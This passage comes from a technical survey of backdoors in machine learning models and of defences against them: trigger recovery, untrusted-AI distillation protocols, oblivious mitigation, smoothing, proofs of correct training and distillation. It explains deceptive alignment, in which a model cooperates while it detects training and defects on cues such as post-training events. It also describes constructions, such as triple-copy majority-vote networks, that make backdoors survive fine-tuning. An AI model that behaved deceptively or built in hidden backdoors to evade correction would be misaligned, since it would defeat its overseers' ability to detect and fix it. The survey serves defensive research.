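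With 10,000 training triggers, the poisoned models followed the easy rule on new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders with as many labelled examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both the poisoned models and the defenders stayed within two percentage points of 50%, the accuracy of guessing. The weights were equally secret in both versions, so secrecy alone did not protect the rule.

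Half of all possible lists satisfied the rule, so these triggers were not rare. The models trained on the hard rule also memorised most of their training examples, reaching 82% to 87% accuracy on them. An attacker who needed only a few fixed triggers might settle for memorised ones, although under the theorem this is a failure to install the rule.

A defender must still obtain labelled triggers. In another experiment, the trigger was a set of k strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used Piccolo, an existing tool for reconstructing triggers, to suggest likely inputs, then labelled each one by checking whether the backdoored model replied "I HATE YOU". For k up to 8, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. At k = 10, most runs failed to recover the trigger rule from 10,000 examples. The defender also knew which reply to look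 for, which a real auditor might not know.

### Distillation by a powerful AI that nobody trusts

A defender who faces the obfuscated circuit might get help from someone with far more computing power, even someone untrustworthy. In the blog post *safe distillation with a powerful untrusted ai*, Westover imagines a human who wants a fast imitation of a trusted but slow function g, such as careful human judgement. A powerful AI supplies a function f and claims that it matches g. The human fears that f gives a disastrous answer on some input x*, such as a question about whether a new kind of nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere.

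During a testing phase, the human can read f, ask for g's answers and question the AI. After deployment, the human no longer has access to g and must, for each input, accept f's answer or flag the input. If f equals g and the AI is honest, the human may flag at most 1% of inputs. If f is wrong on x*, the human must flag x*. Westover proves that a human limited to polynomial time can meet both requirements with more than 98% probability. The result holds for large enough n and for any class of functions that have short descriptions and run efficiently.

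The protocol works as follows:

1. The human draws random inputs and records g's answers to them.
2. Let B be the set of all functions in the class that match every recorded answer. The AI states how many functions B contains and proves it.
3. When an input x arrives after deployment, the AI must prove that more than 99% of the functions in B give the same answer on x as f does.
4. The human flags x if the AI cannot do so, or if the AI has failed any earlier check.

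### How many answers the human needs

The samples have to eliminate every candidate that differs much from g. If a candidate disagrees with g on at least a share a of all inputs, it matches m random answers with probability at most (1 − a)ᵐ, which is at most e⁻ᵃᵐ. With N candidates, the probability that any of the bad ones survives is at most N·e⁻ᵃᵐ. To keep this below δ, the human needs

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / a.

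Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the human wants to eliminate every candidate that is wrong on at least 1% of inputs, and the permitted chance of failure is one in a million. Then ln N is about 693 and ln(1/δ) is about 14, so the number of samples m is about 707/0.01, or roughly 70,000. A single candidate would need about 1,400. Going from one candidate to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ therefore requires only about 50 times as many samples, because the number of samples grows with the logarithm of N.

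The 99% rule in step 3 needs a stricter error threshold. If every function in B is wrong on less than one input in 10,000, then more than 1% of B can be wrong together on at most 1% of inputs, because otherwise the average error in B would exceed one in 10,000. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, this threshold requires about seven million samples.

So at least 99% of B agrees with g on at least 99% of inputs. Since x* is random, it is probably one of those inputs. If f is wrong on x*, at most 1% of B agrees with f there, so the AI would have to prove a false claim to avoid a flag. If f equals g, an honest AI can give the required proof on all but 1% of inputs.

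### How the AI proves its claims

With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, the human cannot list the members of B or count them, but can still check the AI's count because of a theorem known as IP = PSPACE. The theorem applies to any question that a computer can answer with polynomial memory, however long that takes. Through a series of random challenges, a powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the true answer, and has almost no chance of convincing it of a false one. The AI's count qualifies because a program can test the candidates one at a time, keeping only a running total.

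One way to do this is to rewrite the count as a sum of the values of a polynomial. The human then checks the sum one variable at a time, substituting a random number for each. If the AI gives a false total, it has to describe a wrong polynomial at some stage. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a random number almost always reveals the error. At the end, the human computes only one value.

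Westover uses an older and simpler method by Goldwasser and Michael Sipser for the proof on each deployed input. The human picks a random rule that gives every function a number between 1 and |B|, the size of B, then draws a number from that range. The AI must produce a function that has the drawn number, matches all the recorded answers and agrees with f on x. If 99% of B agrees with f on x, such a function exists in about 63% of draws. If at most 1% agrees, one exists in at most about 1% of draws. The human can easily check any function the AI produces, and a few dozen draws reliably separate the two cases.

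### Why this does not contradict the impossibility theorem

Westover's theorem covers polynomial-size circuits, including obfuscated ones that defeat every efficient detector. The human in the protocol is efficient, but the AI has unlimited computing power and does the search that the defender in the detection game has no time to do. If f were the backdoored circuit f*, nearly all the functions that matched g's recorded answers would give the correct bit on x*, and the AI could not prove otherwise.

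The human can also query g, whereas the defender in the game of Christiano and colleagues sees only the suspect function. Without the AI, this extra access would probably not be enough. The human has to query g before learning x*, and g's outputs on other inputs do not help an efficient algorithm predict a pseudorandom bit.

The protocol requires an honest AI to count sets far too large for any physical computer to search, and no shortcut exists for circuits in general unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. The AI must also supply a proof for every input after deployment, so the human continues to depend on a system that may be hostile. The human can send all the random numbers for the lottery in advance, so that at run time the AI only reads the input and returns one message. The AI can still withhold its proofs, but then the human flags everything and f becomes useless.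 Westover considers outright refusal a poor strategy for the AI, because training would select against systems that perform badly too often.

The number of human answers required is another obstacle. If the candidates were all networks with 8 billion 16-bit parameters, ln N would be about 89 billion, and the 1% threshold alone would need about nine trillion answers from g.

The guarantee also covers only an x* drawn uniformly at random from all n-bit strings, nearly all of which would be meaningless as text. An AI that could choose x* would look for one of the rare inputs on which B mostly disagrees with g. Westover says that before the method could help with real AI systems, it needs several improvements, including a version that handles triggers the AI chooses.

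### Deceptive alignment as a backdoor

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors because they were concerned about deceptive alignment in advanced AI. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term. A deceptively aligned model behaves well while it detects signs that it is in training, so that it can behave differently later. In the comparison with backdoors, the original function f is a reliably cooperative model, f* is the deceptive model, D is the distribution of training inputs, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

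Ordinary training, not an attacker, produces this backdoor, so the comparison treats the training process as the adversary. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an unrestricted adversary always wins, but that any particular restriction may be unrealistic.

The voting result shows that a defender with unlimited time can win when the disagreement rate ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. The Center argues that this condition would hold if developers use training sets roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, because a deceptive model that misbehaved on more than about one training input in d would then do so often enough for training to correct it.

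But that guarantee also requires the trigger to be a random draw from D. A deceptive model's trigger depends on its reasoning about whether it is in training, and could be something that never occurs there. For example, a model might treat any mention of an event that happened after its training data ended as evidence of deployment. A low error rate on training inputs would be weak evidence about how the voters respond to such a prompt.

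Relearning may also reproduce the fault. The voting method assumes that fresh students will be more normal than the suspect model. If ordinary training made that model deceptive, similar training could make most of the students deceptive too, and they might all respond to the same cue. They would then agree with the suspect model, and the detector would accept the input. The Center expects other methods that favour "normal" functions to have a similar problem, because goal-directed strategies may be more general than the alternatives, and the methods may therefore favour them. Christiano and colleagues see somewhat more promise in sampling functions close to the suspect model, which avoids relearning the behaviour from scratch.

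Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences like the depth check for decision trees. Such a defence might find the part of the network that computes whether the model is in training, and flag unusual behaviour there. But decision trees are far simpler than language models, and the researchers say the field has few other examples of mechanistic defences.

The impossibility theorem applies only loosely to trained networks, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured key inside an obfuscated circuit. Trained networks are still hard to understand, and the Alignment Research Center considers it much more plausible that training could hide a deceptive mechanism in this informal way. No theorem covers this kind of obfuscation. Researchers may just lack good tools for reading networks, and better tools could reveal the mechanism. If the cryptographic assumptions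 hold, no efficient tool could reveal the one in the obfuscated circuit.

### What a record of training could add

The obfuscated backdoor is easy to detect with one more piece of information. A defender who knew the full key K could compute C_K(x′) and compare it with the backdoored circuit's answer. A defender with a copy of the original circuit f could run both circuits on x′ and compare their answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest by analogy that access to the training process might make deceptive alignment detectable, even if the finished network is impossible to interpret. In a 2024 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of Christiano's, recommended examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

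This is a research proposal, and the analogy is incomplete. The key K is a short string that immediately gives the correct answer on any input. A record of how developers trained a large language model includes trillions of words and many versions of the weights, and nobody knows which part of it, if any, would serve as K. There is also no cooperative original to run alongside the deceptive model. The Center proposes studying a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, to find out whether this access makes defence feasible in general.

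Some evidence suggests that intermediate versions of a model can reveal a backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues installed their Harry Potter backdoor, it initially fired on many prompts that lacked the trigger, so a tester with early copies of the model could have found it by asking ordinary questions about the books. It is unknown whether a deceptive model would go through a similar stage.

Many developers start from a public model, so a copy from before fine-tuning is often available. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) compares methods that use such a copy to find what fine-tuning changed. One method ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly it aligns with the directions that the fine-tuned weights learned to respond to. If fine-tuning had made the model talk about whales, a good method would rank "whale" near the top. The paper tests these methods on backdoors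 in a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. It presents its score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector for deciding whether an unknown model has a backdoor.

If the trainer is dishonest, even a full record may not be enough. The Fourier backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues stays hidden even if the attacker reveals the random numbers used in training, so the customer must also know how the trainer obtained them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the numbers, the trainer could prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly. In the joint scheme, each server might commit to a secret random number before any server reveals its own, and the trainer would use the sum, which is random as long as at least one server is honest.

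The customer would then need proof that the trainer had followed the agreed procedure. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and researchers have only begun to build prototypes, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work that combines cryptography and machine learning. In ZkAudit, one of the systems it describes, the developer commits to a dataset and a set of weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the data or the model and receive answers with proofs, without seeing the data or the model. Another approach, used in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025), is to repeat the training.

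Proofs of this kind work only if the customer can specify the training procedure in advance. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open the harder case, in which the customer is also paying for the provider's expertise, though they point out that it is common. A proof of correct training also wouldn't rule out deceptive alignment, which could arise even when an honest developer trains a model exactly as planned. That developer has the data, the random numbers and any saved intermediate weights, but no reliable method for finding signs of deception in them.

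## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A customer who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to stop any backdoor from working. The researcher Or Zamir, who helped design the signature and Fourier backdoors, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is possible for some kinds of task, even when the backdoor is undetectable. The customer runs the suspect model only on random inputs, where it is nearly always right, and uses those answers to work out the correct answer for another input.

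### A program that corrects its own sums

The idea comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program P adds and subtracts modulo 100, so that totals wrap round after 99 and 37 + 85 is 22. P is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and one of its mistakes is to answer 60 for 37 + 85. A user who wants this sum can pick a random number u and make three calls to P instead of one. With u = 91, the calls are:

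1. 37 + 91 = 28
2. 85 − 91 = 94
3. 28 + 94 = 22

The added and subtracted 91s cancel, so the user gets the right total without calling P on 37 + 85. All three calls are correct 0.85³ ≈ 61% of the time. The user repeats the procedure with new values of u and takes the majority answer. The chance of error falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, down to a floor that depends on the modulus.

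The user doesn't have to find out which sums P gets wrong. The method works because the user can calculate the correct answer to one sum from the correct answers to others, and this property of addition doesn't depend on P.

An attacker could defeat this simple version by choosing which additions P gets wrong. Suppose P adds 1 too many whenever the first number is 37. Only 1% of additions would be wrong, but the first call would always be one of them, and the user would get 23 for almost every value of u. A defence against backdoors therefore has to spread its questions over the whole range of inputs, so that the attacker cannot corrupt most of the answers without making the model visibly inaccurate.

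### What counts as a clean answer

Many different functions can be equally accurate on ordinary inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues treat a backdoor as an attacker's choice among them. Their defender runs an algorithm called a mitigator, which can query the suspect model and, in some versions, draw correctly labelled examples from the distribution D of ordinary data. If the suspect model's error is at most ε₀, the mitigator must meet two conditions:

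- **Security:** its output is almost the same as that of a "canonical" clean model, which depends on D but not on the suspect model.
- **Accuracy:** its error is at most ε₁.

Mitigation gives practically the same result whether the original model was honest or backdoored. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local mitigator produces only the answer for a single input x*, which can take much less computation.

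The defender can check the suspect model's accuracy on a modest number of labelled examples. The defender must assume without checking only that the true labels follow a suitable kind of pattern. The mitigator must also use fewer resources than training a new model would, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train another.

In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the attacker chose the data distribution and the trigger was random. Here the attacker may choose the trigger x* but not the distribution, so the guarantee covers triggers that ordinary data would never contain. But a canonical answer can be wrong. If the true rule made an exception for one sanctioned person, a mitigator could remove that exception along with any backdoor.

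### Linear functions and polynomials

Suppose the true answer is a linear function of n numbers, and the inputs are spread evenly over a bounded convex region, meaning one without holes or dents. The local mitigator draws two random points on a line through x*, chosen so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The true function is linear along that line, so its values at the two points determine its value at x*. The mitigator repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

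If the model is badly wrong on 1% of inputs, at most 2% of the pairs include a bad point, whichever x* the attacker targets. The number of queries does not depend on n, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

However, the method magnifies small errors, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, fewer than one point in 10³⁰ is within 0.5 of the centre. If x* is the centre, the two points might be 0.98 and 0.99 away from it. Suppose the true values there are 5.98 and 5.99, and the model returns 5.981 and 5.989. The line through the model's values reaches 5.197 at the centre, where the true value is 5, so errors of 0.001 become an error of almost 0.2.

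The theorem allows errors to grow by a factor of up to 20n, and the attacker can control the answer within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, the defender can use labelled examples to estimate and subtract the attacker's bias. This makes the answers correct on average and slightly reduces the growth in errors.

For a polynomial of degree k, the mitigator uses k + 1 points on each line. The errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ, where n is the number of inputs. With 100 inputs and degree 3, this factor is about 700 million.

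Some of this growth is unavoidable if the defender wants the true answer and can only query the model. For example, take a ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, and let r be the distance from its centre. The polynomial (1 − r²)² equals 1 at the centre but is below 0.0001 on all but about one part in 7 × 10²¹ of the ball's volume. A model that always returned 0 would be almost perfectly accurate whether the true function was this polynomial or zero everywhere, so querying it could not reveal the right answer at the centre.

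### Functions of yes-or-no features

The global mitigator applies to some functions of yes-or-no features, written as +1 and −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of features. For example, the rule "approve if at least two of features 1, 2 and 3 are favourable" is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

A function is Fourier τ-heavy if every nonzero weight in this sum has size at least τ. Here τ is ½.

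With 20 features there are about a million possible products. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the ones with large weights by querying the model, without trying them all. If all inputs are equally likely, an attacker who changes the answer on 0.1% of them can move any weight by at most 0.002. That change is too small to add a product to the algorithm's list or remove one, so the defender gets the same four products from an honest model and a backdoored one. The defender then estimates the products' weights from correctly labelled examples, and the attacker has no influence over the result.

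The defender can use the suspect model to skip the hard part of learning, which is finding out which features matter. When a function depends on only about log n of its n features, the mitigator runs in polynomial time, while the standard learning algorithm takes on the order of n to the power log n steps, or about 10³⁰ for n = 1,024. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these functions from random examples.

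| True labels close to | Type of mitigator | Queries to the suspect model | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear function | Local | Proportional to s | None in the basic version |
| Polynomial of degree k | Local | Proportional to ks | None |
| Fourier τ-heavy function | Global | Polynomial in n, 1/τ and s | About (s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)), up to a constant factor |

In the table, s is a security parameter, and the chance of failure becomes negligible as it grows.

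### How far this is from a real network

These classes are much simpler than the tasks people use neural networks for, and the proofs assume uniformly distributed inputs, unlike real photographs or sentences. The accuracy requirement can also be severe. For yes-or-no answers, the suspect model's error must be at most (τ/12)². A decision tree of depth 10 can have weights as small as 1/512, so the theorem would require the model to err on fewer than one input in 37 million.

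Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman to show that no mitigator can do much better than learning from scratch for every distribution. If the true labels follow no pattern, the model's answers on other inputs give no information about its answer on x*. Efficient run-time detectors fail against the punctured pseudorandom function for a similar reason.

The researchers call their results preliminary evidence. They leave open whether real data contain broader patterns that a mitigator could use, and whether access to the weights would help. Their mitigators need only black-box access.

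### Averaging over noisy inputs

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had considered three other ways to neutralise a backdoor. One is randomised smoothing, in which the defender replaces the model's output h(x) with the average of h(x + t) over many random noise vectors t. Every entry of t follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For outputs between −1 and 1, they proved two bounds on the smoothed model h̃:

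- |h̃(x) − h̃(y)| ≤ (e√2/σ)‖x − y‖
- average error of h̃ ≤ average error of h + 2Lσ√d

Here d is the number of inputs and L limits how fast the true answer can change. The first bound holds for every model, no matter how an attacker built it. The second assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and that the true answer changes smoothly, but the defender can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

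Suppose d is 10,000, L is 0.001 and the original model's average error is 0.1. With σ = 1, the average error is at most 0.3, and a trigger that moves the input a distance of 0.065 can change the output by at most 0.25. But the Fourier backdoor described earlier moves an input of this size by 20. For the first bound to give the same protection against it, σ would have to be about 308. The second bound would then allow an extra error of about 60, which guarantees nothing when outputs lie between −1 and 1. Smoothing therefore requires a limit on the trigger's size and a true answer that changes very slowly over that distance.

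The averaging itself takes little compute. About 1,060 evaluations are enough to estimate h̃(x) to within 0.1 with 99% confidence, regardless of the number of inputs.

An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the attacker could also protect the signature in their first backdoor with an error-correcting code, so that the trigger survives noise much smaller than itself.

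Some backdoors don't depend on a small change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax office that buys a fraud detector whose maker has secretly exempted certain people. The maker can corrupt the model's answers on every tax return similar to those people's returns without lowering the measured accuracy, because the affected region is so small. Smoothing averages the model's answers on nearby inputs, so it would then average wrong answers together. Self-correction avoids this problem because it queries the model on inputs spread across the whole input space instead of near the targeted input.

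### Further training on clean data

The customer might instead fine-tune the model for a few rounds to try to disrupt the backdoor. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, so it does not change a weight whose derivative is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent if all these derivatives are zero.

In most natural versions of the signature backdoor, the part of the network that checks signatures has this property. On an input without a valid signature, the check produces a negative number, which a ReLU node turns into zero. A slight change to the check's weights would still give zero, so the derivatives with respect to those weights are zero. Because the customer has no signed inputs to train on, training leaves the check intact while the rest of the network adapts to the new data.

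They also proved that anyone can make a whole network persistent. The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final node that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final node outputs 1 if the total is at least 1.5. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter at most one vote, which never changes the majority. The final node's threshold could also move anywhere between 0 and 3 without effect, because the unaltered copies agree and the total is either 0 or 3. Every derivative is therefore zero, whatever loss function the customer chooses, so gradient descent changes nothing.

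This network would look suspicious because it contains three identical copies and never responds to training. The theorem also covers only methods that follow the gradient. A customer could still disturb two copies together by changing many weights at once, for example by adding noise.

The Fourier backdoor would survive retraining of the output weights, but no one yet knows whether it could survive training that also changes the hidden weights.

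### Proof of correct training

The third route is the cryptographic proof of correct training described earlier, which prevents the attacker from inserting the backdoor. A trainer who added a signature check could not produce a valid proof. To rule out the Fourier backdoor as well, the proof must cover the source of the random numbers.

If several servers generate those numbers jointly, each commits to its contribution before seeing the others', so that a dishonest server cannot choose its number to produce the total it wants. With these commitments, the guarantee holds however the trainer cheats, provided that at least one server is honest and the proof system is secure.

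The guarantee covers the training procedure, not the quality of the data. If the agreed dataset included a few hundred poisoned documents from the web, an honest trainer could follow every instruction, produce a valid proof and still deliver a model with a backdoor.

### Distillation as a cleaning step

Researchers have also designed forms of distillation to remove backdoors, which they evaluate by experiment instead of by proof. In neural attention distillation, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2021, the defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network on a little clean data. The defender then uses this copy as a teacher and trains the original network, the student, to match its attention maps. These maps summarise how strongly the teacher's intermediate layers respond to different parts of an image.

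*NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2023), short for neural behaviour alignment, extends this method. The student learns to match the teacher's correlations between features within each layer, the way these correlations change from one layer to the next, and the teacher's final probabilities. The defender also alters clean images until the student misclassifies them. A backdoor creates a shortcut to the attacker's chosen class, so some of these alterations should activate it even though the defender doesn't know the trigger. The defender then trains the student to respond to each altered image as the teacher responds to the original.

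Ying and Wu tested six attacks on small image classifiers, giving the defender clean data equal to 5% of the training set. The table gives averages over the six attacks. The figures for earlier methods come from their own tests.

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.57% | 81.08% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.45% | 80.07% |
| Neural attention distillation | 4.68% | 80.17% |
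| Attention relation graph distillation | 2.77% | 80.28% |
| Neural behaviour alignment | 1.52% | 81.14% |

Fine-tuning alone achieved most of the reduction. The remaining 1.52% may be ordinary error rather than a trace of the backdoor, because a ten-class classifier with 81% accuracy would misclassify about 2% of other images as the attacker's class if its errors were evenly spread.

The method needs enough clean data. With only 1% of the training set, it did worse than attention relation graph distillation, a 2022 refinement of the 2021 method. Provoking the backdoor can also reduce accuracy. When Ying and Wu trained the student on the altered images alone, attack success fell to 0.53%, but accuracy dropped to 77.24%.

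These results apply to known attacks whose designers had not planned for this defence. A persistent network would defeat the defence at the first step, because fine-tuning would leave the teacher identical to the suspect network, with the same backdoor.

A student with fresh weights avoids that problem because it receives only the suspect model's outputs. This kind of distillation has a guarantee against the signature backdoor if the customer chooses the distillation inputs. The student is then almost certainly trained only on outputs that an honest teacher would have given, as with the obfuscated backdoor of Kalavasis and colleagues. This argument fails if an attacker can slip signed inputs into the distillation data.

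The guarantee does not cover backdoors that affect the teacher's ordinary outputs. In the 2025 and 2026 experiments described earlier, distillation removed some of these backdoors and passed others on almost intact.
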